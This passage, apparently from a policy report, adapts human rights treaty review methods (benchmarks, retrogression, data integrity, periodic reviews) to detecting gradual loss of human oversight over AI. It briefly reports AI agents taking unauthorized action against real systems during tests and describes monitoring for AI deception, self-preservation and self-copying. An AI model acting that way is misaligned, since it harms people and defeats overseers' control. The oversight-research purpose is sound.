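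The procedure seems to have had little use. Pilots between 2007 and 2009 tested only the first of its four steps. National experts in Spain, Colombia and Ghana tried out indicators for the right to food, and the project cut its list from 37 to 23. The Spanish team found that many of the indicators suited countries with widespread hunger and farm-based economies, and wanted to drop the one for the share of people without access to land. In Ghana, at least half of the indicators were already in use. Experts who reviewed the pilots in Berlin in 2009 noted that the other three steps needed more work.

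HURIDOCS reported in 2010 that the committee had agreed in principle that the procedure was useful, and that the next step was a formal request to about five states. A later guide to monitoring these rights, *The OPERA Framework*, observed that nobody had fully worked out the assessment step. Some states set targets without negotiation. The United Kingdom, for example, told the committee it aimed to reduce inequalities in health outcomes by 10 percent by 2010. In 2016 the committee was still recommending that the UK develop and apply indicators and benchmarks, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *ICESCR concluding observations 2016, paragraph 71*.

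### Scoring a state against the best result at its income level

Another way to set a benchmark is to look at what other countries have achieved with the same resources. Susan Randolph, Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Terra Lawson-Remer did this in the Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment Index, or SERF Index, first published in 2009. Randolph, Badenhorst and colleagues (2025), in *SERF Index Methodology*, argue that without such a comparison, states' discretion over their benchmarks gives them an "escape hatch" from their duties. The Human Rights Measurement Initiative, which scores countries on a wider range of rights, uses the index for its economic and social scores.

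The method begins with a graph for each indicator. Randolph, Kehoe Rowden and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology Handbook*, plot each country's result against its income per person, using all years since 1990 for which they have data. They then fit a curve along the upper edge of the points. This curve, the "achievement possibilities frontier", gives the best result that countries have achieved at each level of income. A country's score is:

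score = 100 × (actual value − minimum value) / (frontier value − minimum value)

The minimum is roughly the level expected in a very poor country that gave these rights no priority. For child survival it is 75 percent, the lowest value on record, because most children survive even where the government does little. For primary school enrolment it is zero, because schooling depends heavily on the state.

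India's score for the right to food shows the calculation. In 2022, 68.3 percent of Indian children under five were not stunted (unusually short for their age). The frontier at India's income was 95.3 percent, and the minimum was 26 percent, which Bangladesh recorded in 1991. India was therefore 42.3 points above the minimum out of a possible 69.3, a score of 61 percent.

A country's score can fall while its people's lives improve. Suppose 70 percent of a country's children attend primary school when the frontier for its income level is 90 percent. By the next review, enrolment has risen to 72 percent, but the country has also grown richer, and the frontier for its new income level is 95 percent. The table shows the country's scores using the handbook's minimum of zero for enrolment and, for comparison, a minimum of 20 percent.

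| | Enrolment | Frontier | Score, minimum of 0 | Score, minimum of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 70% | 90% | 78% | 71% |
| Second review | 72% | 95% | 76% | 69% |

The score falls because the state could have afforded to do better by now. Judging a state by what it can afford is close to what progressive realization requires, whereas a committee that looked only at enrolment would have recorded a small success. Randolph and colleagues build the curve to be stable over the medium term, so a country's benchmark rises mainly because its income does.

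A country scores 100 percent if it does as well as the best performers at its income level, but in a very poor country many people may still not have enough food. The initiative therefore publishes a second score that compares every country with the best result at any income level. India scores 59.2 percent on this second measure.

Rich countries face a further test. For stunting, the frontier stops rising at an income of $16,000 per person, so a richer country can't blame a lack of money. Egypt and Malaysia had almost the same share of children who were not stunted in 2022, but Malaysia's income was nearly twice Egypt's. Randolph and colleagues adjust the scores of such countries as follows, where *S* is the original score, *Y* the country's income and *Y*ₚ the income at which the frontier levels off:

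adjusted score = 100 × (*S* / 100)^√(*Y* / *Y*ₚ)

Malaysia's score drops from about 73 to 64 percent, while Egypt, which is barely above $16,000, loses only about 0.2 points.

### Objections to frontiers drawn from past performance

A resource-adjusted score can also rise when enrolment falls, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect decline. In the enrolment example, if a recession moves the country back down the curve and enrolment falls from 72 to 70 percent, its score rises from 76 to 78. The second score would show the fall, because its benchmark doesn't depend on income. Reviewers who use a resource-adjusted score should therefore always read it beside the unadjusted figure.

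Income also leaves out much of what determines a result. Kenya's government in 2013 may not have been able to match the Philippines' health record from 1994, even though income per person was about the same, because the two countries differ in many ways that neither government controls. A frontier also depends on the few best results, so one unusual country or one bad survey can raise the standard for every country. Randolph and colleagues partly guard against this by leaving out countries in civil war. They also adjust the incomes of former Soviet republics and Eastern European countries that briefly became much poorer in the 1990s, since these would otherwise seem to have achieved remarkable results with very little money. *Measuring Compliance* (2017) proposes a statistical model that allows for several explanatory factors and for noise, which is fairer but harder for a committee to explain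 to a government.

Randolph and colleagues argue convincingly that a benchmark based on a government's budget would reward it for collecting little, since a government chooses how much to tax. This answers the complaint that a state can spend only its budget and not the whole national income.

The best result so far may be well below what is possible. If every government at a certain income has neglected sanitation, the frontier is low and the government that neglected it least scores 100 percent. Scores can also be out of date. Randolph and colleagues use survey results up to ten years old when nothing newer exists, so a score for 2022, published in 2025, could describe conditions in 2012. Governments may also dislike being compared. *The OPERA Framework* reports concern within the UN that comparing countries could be "politically explosive", and Riedel's procedure avoided such comparisons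 by treating each country separately.

### Retrogression, and who has to justify it

The doctrine on retrogression compares a state with its own past, so it needs neither a negotiated target nor a list of other countries' results. *Unwinding Retrogression* breaks the committee's original sentence on it, in *General comment No. 3*, into five questions:

1. Is the measure a step backwards?
2. Is the state using the maximum of its available resources?
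3. Did it take the measure deliberately?
4. Did it consider the measure carefully?
5. Can it justify the measure by reference to all the rights in the covenant?

In 2008, the committee added criteria in *General comment No. 19*, on social security. It would ask whether the state had a reasonable justification for the measure, had examined the alternatives thoroughly, and had given the affected groups a genuine part in the decision. It would also ask whether the measure was discriminatory, would have a lasting effect, or would deprive anyone of the minimum essential level of the right, and whether anyone independent had reviewed it within the country.

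In May 2012, in response to austerity after the financial crisis, the committee's chair set out another version in a letter to all state parties. Austerity policies had to be temporary, necessary and proportionate, must not discriminate, and had to protect a minimum core of each right. *Unwinding Retrogression* points out that reviews can be ten years apart, so a cut could last most of a decade, end shortly before the review, and pass as temporary.

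The burden of justification has moved towards the state. *General comment No. 3* did not specify who had to prove what, and in practice the complainant probably had to prove most of it. Under *General comment No. 19*, the state has to rebut a strong presumption against backward steps. The complainant still has to show that a backward step occurred, and may have to show that it was deliberate.

The committee has never settled whether "deliberate" means that the state took the measure on purpose or that it intended the harm. British governments plainly adopted austerity on purpose, but no public evidence shows that they meant to lower living standards. If the word requires intent to harm, a government can escape responsibility simply by denying that intent. An AI review would need the first meaning, since much of the loss could be unintended.

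A similar distinction affects how early a committee can act. Aoife Nolan, Nicholas Lusiani and Christian Courtis separate backward steps in the law from backward steps in people's lives. If a parliament repeals a law that guarantees social housing, anyone can see the step by comparing the old and new texts, even before the repeal takes effect. If the law stays the same but demand outgrows the supply of homes, proving a decline takes years of data. The committee did find a decline of this kind in Spain, but the complainant in that case had applied for social housing without success for twelve years. *Unwinding Retrogression* suggests comparing budgets and policies on paper in the same way, and giving more weight to forecasts and to testimony from the people affected.

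The committee has used the doctrine rarely and late. Its concluding observations mentioned retrogression only nine times in the five years after the crisis of 2007–08, when many governments were cutting services. By about 2018, it had asked about retrogression explicitly in just 3 of the 207 available lists of written questions. Ireland began austerity measures in 2008, but the committee did not examine them until 2015, when it advised Ireland to phase them out. The committee was slow even though it had a clear legal standard and an obvious crisis. An AI review would probably have neither, so it would need simpler questions and a trigger that did not depend on the date of the next meeting.

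### Three ways to set a baseline for AI

Without a treaty that sets a level of human control, an AI review has no agreed benchmark. It also can't start with a frontier, because no society has a long record of using advanced AI widely and keeping it under control. Comparing today's agencies or companies with one another is risky, since competition may push them all in the same direction. If every benefits office checks AI decisions less carefully each year, the best of them will still look good. The SERF Index mostly avoids this problem by keeping old results on the graph, and an AI review could do the same once it had built up past results.

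One option is to measure each indicator in a fixed starting year, such as 2027, and compare all later values with that one. Reviewers could then see small losses add up, and nobody would have to agree on an ideal. But the starting year may be a bad one. If Michigan had chosen 2014, during its wave of false fraud findings, the state could have reported improvement for years while still treating claimants badly. A fixed year also makes every change look like a loss, even changes that most people welcome.

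Another option is to set a floor, such as a rule that caseworkers must catch at least 60 percent of planted errors, or that an office must be able to run for a month without AI. Similarly, in human rights law, a backward step that is incompatible with the covenant's core obligations counts as a violation, and the state cannot rely on the usual justifications. A floor requires no historical data and leaves little room for argument. But somebody has to choose the number without much evidence, and an office that starts well above it can decline for years before anyone objects.

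The third option is a duty to justify any decline. An agency or company whose result fell would have to explain why, what alternatives it had considered, and whether the people affected had a say. Unlike the other two options, this allows for good reasons to delegate more to AI. But the reviewers might receive hundreds of explanations and read few of them closely. It is also unclear who should explain some declines, such as a gradual shift to most people getting their news from three AI systems. The designer would have to name a responsible body for each indicator in advance, or accept that some declines will be recorded but not explained.

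Reviewers using these options would detect the same decline at very different times. In the example below, caseworkers catch 80 percent of planted errors in 2027. Managers then reduce the time for each case from ten minutes to six, and the share caught falls by four points a year. Reviewers ignore any difference of less than five points, because it could be chance.

| Rule | When it first requires an explanation |
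|---|---|
| Compare each year with the year before | Never |
| Compare each year with 2027 | 2029, at 72% |
| Floor of 60% | 2033, at 56% |
| Duty to justify any decision that could weaken oversight | 2027, when managers cut the time |

Reviewers who use the first rule would miss the decline entirely, though it may seem the natural way to run a periodic review. The last rule is the fastest because it applies to a decision, which reviewers can assess on paper. It fails if managers don't report the decision, or if there was no decision and staff just became less careful. Reviewers would then have to rely on the measured fall, which depends on the 2027 figure.

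The most workable design combines the options. Comparison with the fixed year would show that something had declined, and the duty to justify would determine what happened next. Floors would apply only to the few abilities that would be very hard to rebuild, such as the ability to turn a system off and do the work by hand.

Reviewers would still have to judge the explanations, and some would be difficult. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 errors a year and caseworkers catch 80 percent of them, so 2,000 wrong decisions reach claimants. A new version makes only 2,500 errors a year, but caseworkers now catch 20 percent, so 2,000 still get through. The agency can fairly say that claimants are no worse off and that its staff have more time for other work. But it has lost most of its protection against a bad update. If the error rate returned to its old level, 8,000 wrong decisions would reach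 claimants. Whether to accept this risk is a political choice, and the review should present it as one, with both figures.

### Shifting baselines

People who live through a slow change tend to forget where it started. In a 1995 article, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured later losses from there. Stocks had fallen further by the time the next generation began, so each generation saw only a modest part of the total decline. Pauly recalled a colleague's grandfather who fished in the waters between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got caught in his mackerel nets. Scientists had no systematic way to use such stories, so their calculations left out the earlier abundance.

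With AI this could happen within a few years, because it takes only a change of staff. A caseworker who joins the office in 2031 learns to decide a case in six minutes and sees colleagues catch 64 percent of planted errors. If she is asked two years later whether oversight has weakened, she might truthfully say that it has slipped a little, because she is comparing it with 2031. The experts on the review committee and the ministers who answer to it change too. Interviews are useful for other purposes, but they are a poor substitute for a baseline.

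Some baselines can wait, because reviewers can reconstruct them later. Old laws remain in the archives, and national accounts will still show labour's share of income in 2026. But nobody can go back and test how many errors caseworkers caught in 2026, how long an office could have run without AI, or how many officials could have refused to take part in a police operation. A designer with a small budget should measure these first, even if only roughly.

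The record must also include the method, because a later test with easier errors could hide a real decline. Testers should keep the original files and scoring rules sealed and reuse some of them each time. The Spanish team that tested Riedel's indicators similarly recommended that each survey have a note on its method that stays the same over time.

Many offices adopted AI before anybody measured how their staff worked without it. Reviewers can still estimate part of this missing baseline by testing staff in offices that have not yet adopted AI. These offices may be unusual, perhaps because they are smaller or handle harder cases, so their results would give only a rough idea of what the others have lost.

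## Gathering the data and checking what is reported

A false figure distorts every later comparison that uses it, and the body under review often supplies the figures. A health ministry counts the children it has vaccinated, and a benefits agency counts the decisions its caseworkers have checked. Reviewers therefore need other sources and an understanding of how each one tends to be inaccurate.

### The main sources and their biases

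The United Nations sorts human rights data into four groups: records of violations, official statistics (including household surveys), surveys of perceptions and opinions, and expert judgements. Committees also receive shadow reports from civil society groups and information from national human rights institutions, public bodies that a state creates to monitor rights independently of the government. The table lists how each source might mislead, along with a rough equivalent for AI.

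| Source | How it can mislead | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | The government under review collects them, and may neglect subjects that embarrass it | A benefits agency's own figures on overrides |
| Records of violations | They contain only the cases that someone reported | Databases of AI incidents |
| Household surveys | People may misread a question or fear answering it, and the sample may leave out some groups | Surveys of where people get their news |
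| Expert coding | Experts can score only what their source documents describe | Panels that rate the power of companies and governments |
| Shadow reports | Campaigners choose cases that support their cause, and can investigate least where repression is worst | Reports by unions and claimants' groups |
| National human rights institutions | The government may control their budget and appointments | A national audit office or AI safety institute |

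Official statistics are central to treaty reviews because states have committed themselves to reporting. OHCHR considers them reasonably reliable, since they come from censuses, surveys and registers with standard methods, but thinks reviewers should usually add data from outside government. Even a professional statistical office can come under pressure. Carlos Noriega, who directed Argentina's statistical office, left his post in 1976, and colleagues reported that the new military government had forced him out for refusing to tamper with official figures. Suspected agents of the government or of paramilitary groups detained him the next year and presumably killed him. According to the United Nations, Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev used manipulated figures on infant mortality.

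### Why recorded violations can rise when monitoring improves

Suppose police mistreat 1,000 detainees in a year and 200 of them complain. The government then opens a complaints office that people trust. Two years later the police mistreat 600 detainees and 300 complain. Recorded violations have risen by half, while actual violations have fallen by 40 percent. The United Nations lists awareness campaigns, easier procedures, more credible institutions and the chance of compensation as causes of such a rise.

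Complaints are still useful for judging how a government responds. When Philip Alston was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, he sorted governments' replies to his letters into five categories: largely satisfactory, cooperative but incomplete, rejection without adequate evidence, bare acknowledgement, and no reply. The number of victims who come forward affects a government's share of satisfactory replies much less than it affects the number of complaints. Reviewers could sort AI companies' replies to incident reports in the same way.

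Expert scores can have the same problem if the documents that the experts read have it. In *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, Clark and Sikkink examined this for Latin America, using two scores common in statistical studies. Both draw on the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department, which are longer and cover more kinds of abuse than they did in the 1970s. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1, for a country under the rule of law, to 5, for terror against the whole population. The Cingranelli-Richards index gives 0 to 2 points for each of four abuses: political imprisonment, torture, political killing and disappearances. A country gets 0 for any abuse with 50 or more cases a year, so a government that cut political killings from 5,000 to 60 would still score 0 for them.

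In a 2010 draft of the paper, Clark and Sikkink found that both scores were correlated with the length of the reports, even after they allowed for the level of abuse. In Brazil, scores for later years of widespread police abuse were comparable to those for the earlier period of mass killings and disappearances. Scores also tended to stay at the worst level once they had reached it, so they showed deterioration more readily than improvement. Clark and Sikkink call these effects mild to moderate, but the effects matter a good deal to anyone looking for a slow decline, because a country that has only become easier to observe can appear to be getting worse.

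Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). AI may have become more harmful, more people may have used it, or more people may have been looking for incidents. Dividing the count by the amount of use would correct only for the growth in use, and companies hold most of the figures needed to do that.

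### How candid states are in their own reports

A state that describes its own record has a reason to leave out the bad parts. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, measured how far states include them anyway. They used four dimensions to code every report governments had submitted to the Committee against Torture, the treaty body for the UN convention on torture.

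| Dimension | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 0: only good news about laws and programmes | 2: systematic account of gaps in the law |
| Compliance | 0: nothing about what happens in practice | 3: systematic account of failings in practice, with steps to fix them |
| Data | 0: no statistics relevant to the treaty | 1: at least one relevant set |
| Responsiveness | 0: ignores the committee's earlier concerns or mentions them only in passing | 3: describes action on most of them |

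The first three scores add up to a quality score of 0 to 6. Responsiveness applies only from a state's second report onwards, because the state has no earlier findings to answer in its first. Reports averaged 3.3 for quality and 1.6 for responsiveness, so in a typical report the state admitted some problems and defended current policy on others.

Creamer and Simmons stress that these scores measure candour, not accuracy. A government could admit that its prisons serve too little food and propose a better diet, but omit what happens in its interrogation rooms, and the coders would have no way of knowing. Creamer and Simmons also found no significant relationship between the quality of a state's reports and its record on torture, so a committee can't treat a frank report as a sign of good conduct or an evasive one as proof of abuse.

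Reports improved over the years, and states' later reports were better on average than their first ones. Governments may have become more willing to engage, or may have learned what the committee wants to hear. The committee's recommendations had also become more specific, which makes them easier to answer. Selection could explain part of the trend too, because the most sincere states may be the ones that keep reporting, and states that never report get no score. But first reports also improved over the years, and states writing their first report had no reporting experience of their own to learn from. Creamer and Simmons think governments copied from one another. The UN issued new guidelines in 2004, but these can't explain the improvement in the ten years before.

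Democracies, especially new ones, wrote better reports. States with a national human rights institution were more responsive to the committee, but their reports were no more candid once the researchers controlled for other factors. Reviewers could easily score AI companies' safety reports on the same four dimensions, though they should expect companies to learn the scoring scheme and admit a few harmless problems.

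### How staff altered the World Bank's Doing Business data

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It is a useful case because lawyers hired by the Bank later reconstructed in detail how the figures changed, in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

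China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that this did not reflect their reforms. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, because its score had improved less than those of countries ranked near it. On 16 October 2017 the team approved the report for printing, and the next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's leaders to discuss how China could do better.

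The staff tried several ways to raise China's ranking. Adding Hong Kong's figures would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have raised other countries too. A small group then looked for individual data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had a similar law, so the change would not affect any other score. The three changes returned China to 78th place.

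Staff altered the figures of three more countries in the 2020 edition:

- **Saudi Arabia** received an extra point for its treatment of debts and a shorter estimate of the time firms needed to comply with a new sales tax. This moved it past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries.
- **The United Arab Emirates** had a similar tax system, so its figures changed too, though its rank did not.
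- **Azerbaijan** lost credit for three reforms, and with it nearly two points and its place on the list. The team had checked Azerbaijan's data and confirmed most of the reforms.

Machen and colleagues attributed the changes for China to pressure from Kim's aides and from Georgieva, but found no evidence that Kim directly ordered the changes. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

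Members of the team reported the changes internally in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the first, and only once a manager they feared had left the Bank. No outside reader had caught the changes. Some team members worked on short contracts and could have lost the right to live in the United States along with their jobs. They also had few written rules to appeal to. The Bank paused the next edition and ordered reviews and audits. In September 2021 it said that trust in its research was "vital" and announced that it would discontinue the report (World Bank, 2021).

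The published ranks did not reveal the problem, because China was 78th in both editions. Reviewers tend to be suspicious of sudden jumps, but someone who wants to hide a decline will make the figures look unchanged. The ranking also created much of the pressure to alter the data. If the Bank had published only scores, it could have reported an improvement for China without altering anything.

### Goodhart's law and the defences against it

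Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s. It can apply even when nobody falsifies anything. If a benefits agency requires caseworkers to override 5 percent of the AI's recommendations, they will do so, perhaps by picking cases in which the override makes little difference. The override rate will then meet the target but no longer measure whether anyone is checking the recommendations.

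Governments tried to raise their rankings in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, and the Bank sold some of them advice on improving what the index measured. Machen and colleagues describe this as a conflict of interest, since the Bank wanted to show that its advice worked. An institution that reviews AI should not also sell advice on how to pass the review.

Reviewers can defend themselves by using several sources for one attribute, preferably run by people who do not share data. Two incomplete lists can even reveal how many cases both have missed. Suppose that an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, records 200 wrongful refusals of benefits in a year. An advice charity records 150, and 30 of these are also on the ombudsman's list. The charity's cases suggest that the ombudsman finds one refusal in five, so the total is about 1,000. In general:

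estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

If monitoring then improves, the lists might grow to 400 and 300 cases, with 120 on both. The number of distinct recorded cases would rise from 320 to 580, but the estimated total would still be 1,000. The formula assumes that all cases are equally likely to appear on a given list, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. If the charity sends its clients to the ombudsman, the estimate will be too low because more cases will appear on both lists than the formula assumes.

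Rotating the indicators makes it harder to prepare for a test. Suppose caseworkers catch 60 percent of planted errors of every type, and special training raises this to 90 percent for the types it covers. If testers always use the same four types, the agency can train for those and report 90 percent. If testers draw at random from twenty types, training for four of them raises the expected result only to 66 percent, which is also the true average across all twenty. However, changing the indicators breaks the comparison with the baseline. A sensible compromise is to keep a fixed core, rotate the rest, and treat a growing gap between the two as a sign of gaming.

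Machen and colleagues recommend independent audits, published raw data, written procedures and tighter control over late changes, among other remedies. They also suggest that senior managers authorize changes to the method, but this would have been little protection in 2017, when the pressure came from the top. Raw data would have helped less than it might seem, because the staff chose changes they could defend, and an outsider would have needed the earlier draft to notice them. An AI review should therefore deposit its first complete set of figures with an outside auditor before any government or company sees it, and publish every later change with the reason for it.

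### What AI companies hold, and what they choose to publish

Private companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Their usage logs show what people ask AI systems to do and, in some cases, whether people act on the answers. Records of computing capacity show who runs large models and on what scale. Contracts show what governments buy and which uses the supplier has forbidden.

Companies release some of this data voluntarily. Anthropic's "Who's in Charge?" study drew on conversations that no outsider could have collected. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten rounds of testing, according to Schwab and colleagues. Disclosures like these would score well for candour on Creamer and Simmons's scale.

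A review could not depend on reports that companies publish voluntarily. The company chooses the subject, the definitions and the date, and can stop publishing when the results become embarrassing. If one company counts conversations and another counts users, their figures can't be compared. A developer that publishes its incidents may also lose business, because it can look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes nothing.

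### What the law obliges them to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk, to evaluate them and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues looked for similar rules in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions except the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

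Reporting laws of this kind suit sudden accidents better than slow change. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues compared the European and Californian rules and found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If the same AI fault led each of 1,000 benefits offices to refuse five valid claims a month, there would be 60,000 wrongful refusals a year, and perhaps no office would have a serious incident to report. A legislature that wanted to detect gradual disempowerment would have to require regular totals, such as the number of decisions an AI system made and the share that a person changed.

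Existing regulators may be able to provide some of these figures. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies that govern general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, and that duties usually fall on AI's users rather than its developers. A bank supervisor or a welfare inspectorate may therefore be able to ask for data on oversight without a new AI law.

### What open sources can reveal

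Outsiders can learn some things from public information. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists and identified twelve kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. In one of their two scenarios, which is fairly close to gradual disempowerment, an institution lawfully installs an AI agent that then goes beyond what its operators intended. The table gives their ratings for five of the traces.

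| Trace | How feasible to observe | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post, showing manipulative or disobedient AI | High | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| AI systems making unexpected connections or copying themselves | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |

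The ratings are expert judgements, and there is no confirmed case to test them against. Bollinger and colleagues also concede that many of the most informative traces, such as a model's internal logs, are not public. They conclude that open sources can complement other evidence but can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

Procurement records are probably the most useful of these for detecting a slow decline. If an agency's spending on AI decisions doubles over five years while its budget for caseworkers halves, a reviewer has good reason to ask who is still checking the decisions. Besides leaving out secret contracts, the records can miss AI that arrives as an update to software the agency already uses, because there may be no new contract.

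Job advertisements are not among the twelve traces, but they could fill some of those gaps. If an agency stops advertising for people who can decide claims and starts advertising for people to monitor a system that does, that gives some indication of its plans. The wording may also show whether it still wants applicants who know the benefit rules. Advertisements are weak evidence of what happened next, because an employer may fill a post differently from the description or not at all. Reviewers should use them to decide what to investigate.

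Several weak signs can justify a closer look before any one of them proves much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method for this, called indications and warning, from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list potential indicators, which are events that would be worrying if they occurred, and keep these separate from indications, which are documented cases. The institute proposes seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and a gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Its warning levels run from 0, when nobody has observed any of them, to 5, a fundamental failure of control. Level 1 means cases in research only, level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, level 3 means consistent patterns across several deployments, and level 4 means widespread incidents or measurable harm.

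Separating what people fear from what they have documented would improve almost any AI review. The levels need careful interpretation because they rise with the number of documented incidents. A country that began to look harder for incidents could move from level 2 to level 3 with no change in its AI systems. The seven indicators also describe how AI systems behave, so an office whose staff had stopped checking a perfectly obedient system would remain at level 0. Bollinger and colleagues noticed in their interviews that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically and hand over authority that they never meant to give. To detect this, reviewers would have to observe the operators, for example by testing whether they catch planted errors.

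### Voluntary disclosure, legal duties and inspection compared

The table compares the three ways of getting data from companies. The entries on cost are rough judgements.

| | Cost | Reliability | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Low | Low, because the company chooses what to publish | Bad news, and anything that would allow comparison with competitors |
| Legal duty to report | Moderate, since officials must define each figure and check the returns | Medium, because figures are comparable but the company still compiles them | Whatever the law's authors did not think to define |
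| Inspection | High | High, if inspectors choose what to examine | Companies and periods that they did not inspect |

The World Bank investigation suggests how much work a thorough inspection takes. The lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people. They needed nearly eight months to investigate the figures for four countries in two editions of one report. They still could not recover messages from some phones, because the Bank wiped devices when employees left or upgraded. A legal duty to keep logs for, say, ten years would cost far less than regular inspections and would make later inspections more useful.

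Occasional inspections can also make companies report more honestly. Suppose a company gains *G* from a false figure, a regulator inspects it with probability *p*, an inspection exposes the falsehood with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. If the company cares only about money, it does better by lying whenever *G* is greater than *p* × *q* × *F*. For a gain of $10 million, a one-in-five chance of inspection and an even chance of exposure, the fine must be above $100 million to deter lying. If the regulator inspects every year, the threshold falls to $20 million. Regulators could not inspect every business that uses AI each year, but they could realistically inspect the few companies that build the leading models.

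Regulators can also make honest reporting less risky for companies. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) cites the US energy regulator, which often closes cases without penalty when companies report their own violations. Employees also need a safe way to report false figures to someone outside their own management. The *Doing Business* staff knew about false figures in October 2017, but the World Bank's leadership did not act on them until 2020.

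## Holding the reviews and getting findings acted upon

Accurate figures have little effect unless somebody has to answer for them. Under the human rights treaties, government officials answer to a committee in public at periodic reviews and later receive its written recommendations. The procedure is sensible, but many reviews now don't take place because the UN is short of money. The best studies suggest that repeated reviews lead to modest improvements, largely because people in the country under review use them.

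### One review from start to finish

In the standard procedure, a review begins when the state submits its report. Creamer and Simmons explain in *The Proof Is in the Process* that states must report every two to five years, depending on the treaty. States put general information about the country in a separate "common core document" that all the committees use, so each report can concentrate on one treaty.

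The committee then asks one of its members, the country rapporteur, to prepare the review. The rapporteur and a small working group draft a "list of issues", written questions about whatever the report omitted or left unclear. On the women's rights committee, the group has five experts and the state gets six weeks to reply, according to Human Rights in China (2020). In June 2026 a member of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that drafting the list was almost as much work as a whole review, because the experts had to read all the same material (United Nations, *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*, 2026).

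Civil society groups and national human rights institutions send in shadow reports before the meeting. The Committee against Torture typically receives more than five for each state report, according to *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019). After Ecuador reported in 2009, for example, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's account. In its findings, the committee pointed out the discrepancy.

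The meeting, which the UN calls a "constructive dialogue", consists of two or three public sessions of three hours each in Geneva. The government's delegation makes an opening statement. The rapporteur then goes through the missing information, the laws that conflict with the treaty and the earlier recommendations the government has not acted on, and other members add their own questions. Officials answer on the spot or promise to reply in writing. Members often avoid direct accusations by asking the delegation to comment on a campaign group's allegations, but they can be blunt. One told Colombia's delegation that the "vagueness and evasiveness" of its replies made a real dialogue difficult. Some governments dislike the format, and Spain has complained of a "frustrated feeling of not having been heard".

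Afterwards the committee publishes its concluding observations. Most lawyers agree that these do not bind the state, although courts sometimes cite them. Niger submitted the first state report in January 1970, but the committees began passing judgment on individual countries only after the Cold War, because a bloc of members coordinated by the Soviet Union stopped them throughout the 1980s. A designer should therefore write the power to publish findings into the founding rules of an AI review, because members who represent the reviewed parties' interests may block it later.

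The table applies the same steps to the benefits agency whose managers cut the time for each case from ten minutes to six.

| Step | Human rights review | Review of the agency's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Government describes laws, practice and statistics | Agency reports planted-error results, staffing and changes to its systems |
| List of issues | Committee asks about gaps | Reviewers ask why the share of errors caught fell from 80 to 72 percent |
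| Shadow reports | Campaign groups and human rights institutions | Claimants' groups and the caseworkers' union |
| Dialogue | Delegation answers in public | Agency's director and its AI supplier answer in public |
| Concluding observations | Recommended reforms | Restore the ten minutes, or show that six are enough |
| Follow-up | Written reply on a few urgent points | Another planted-error test within a year |

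### Sending the questions first

Under the simplified reporting procedure, the committee sends its questions first, and the state's answers count as its report. The Committee against Torture introduced this approach, other committees adopted it, and in 2014 the UN General Assembly encouraged all of them to use it. States write less about matters that don't interest the committee. Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* (2026) points out that the committee also gains some control over the timetable, because it can start work without waiting for a report.

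The results have been mixed. The Committee against Torture has kept up with its workload, and one of its members told the chairs' meeting in June 2026 that the procedure had made dialogues more focused and practical. The procedure was also supposed to produce more reports, but the number that arrive each year has fallen steeply since 2019. States that receive questions from the Human Rights Committee, which monitors civil and political rights, often miss the one-year deadline for answering, and the committee's preparation is then wasted.

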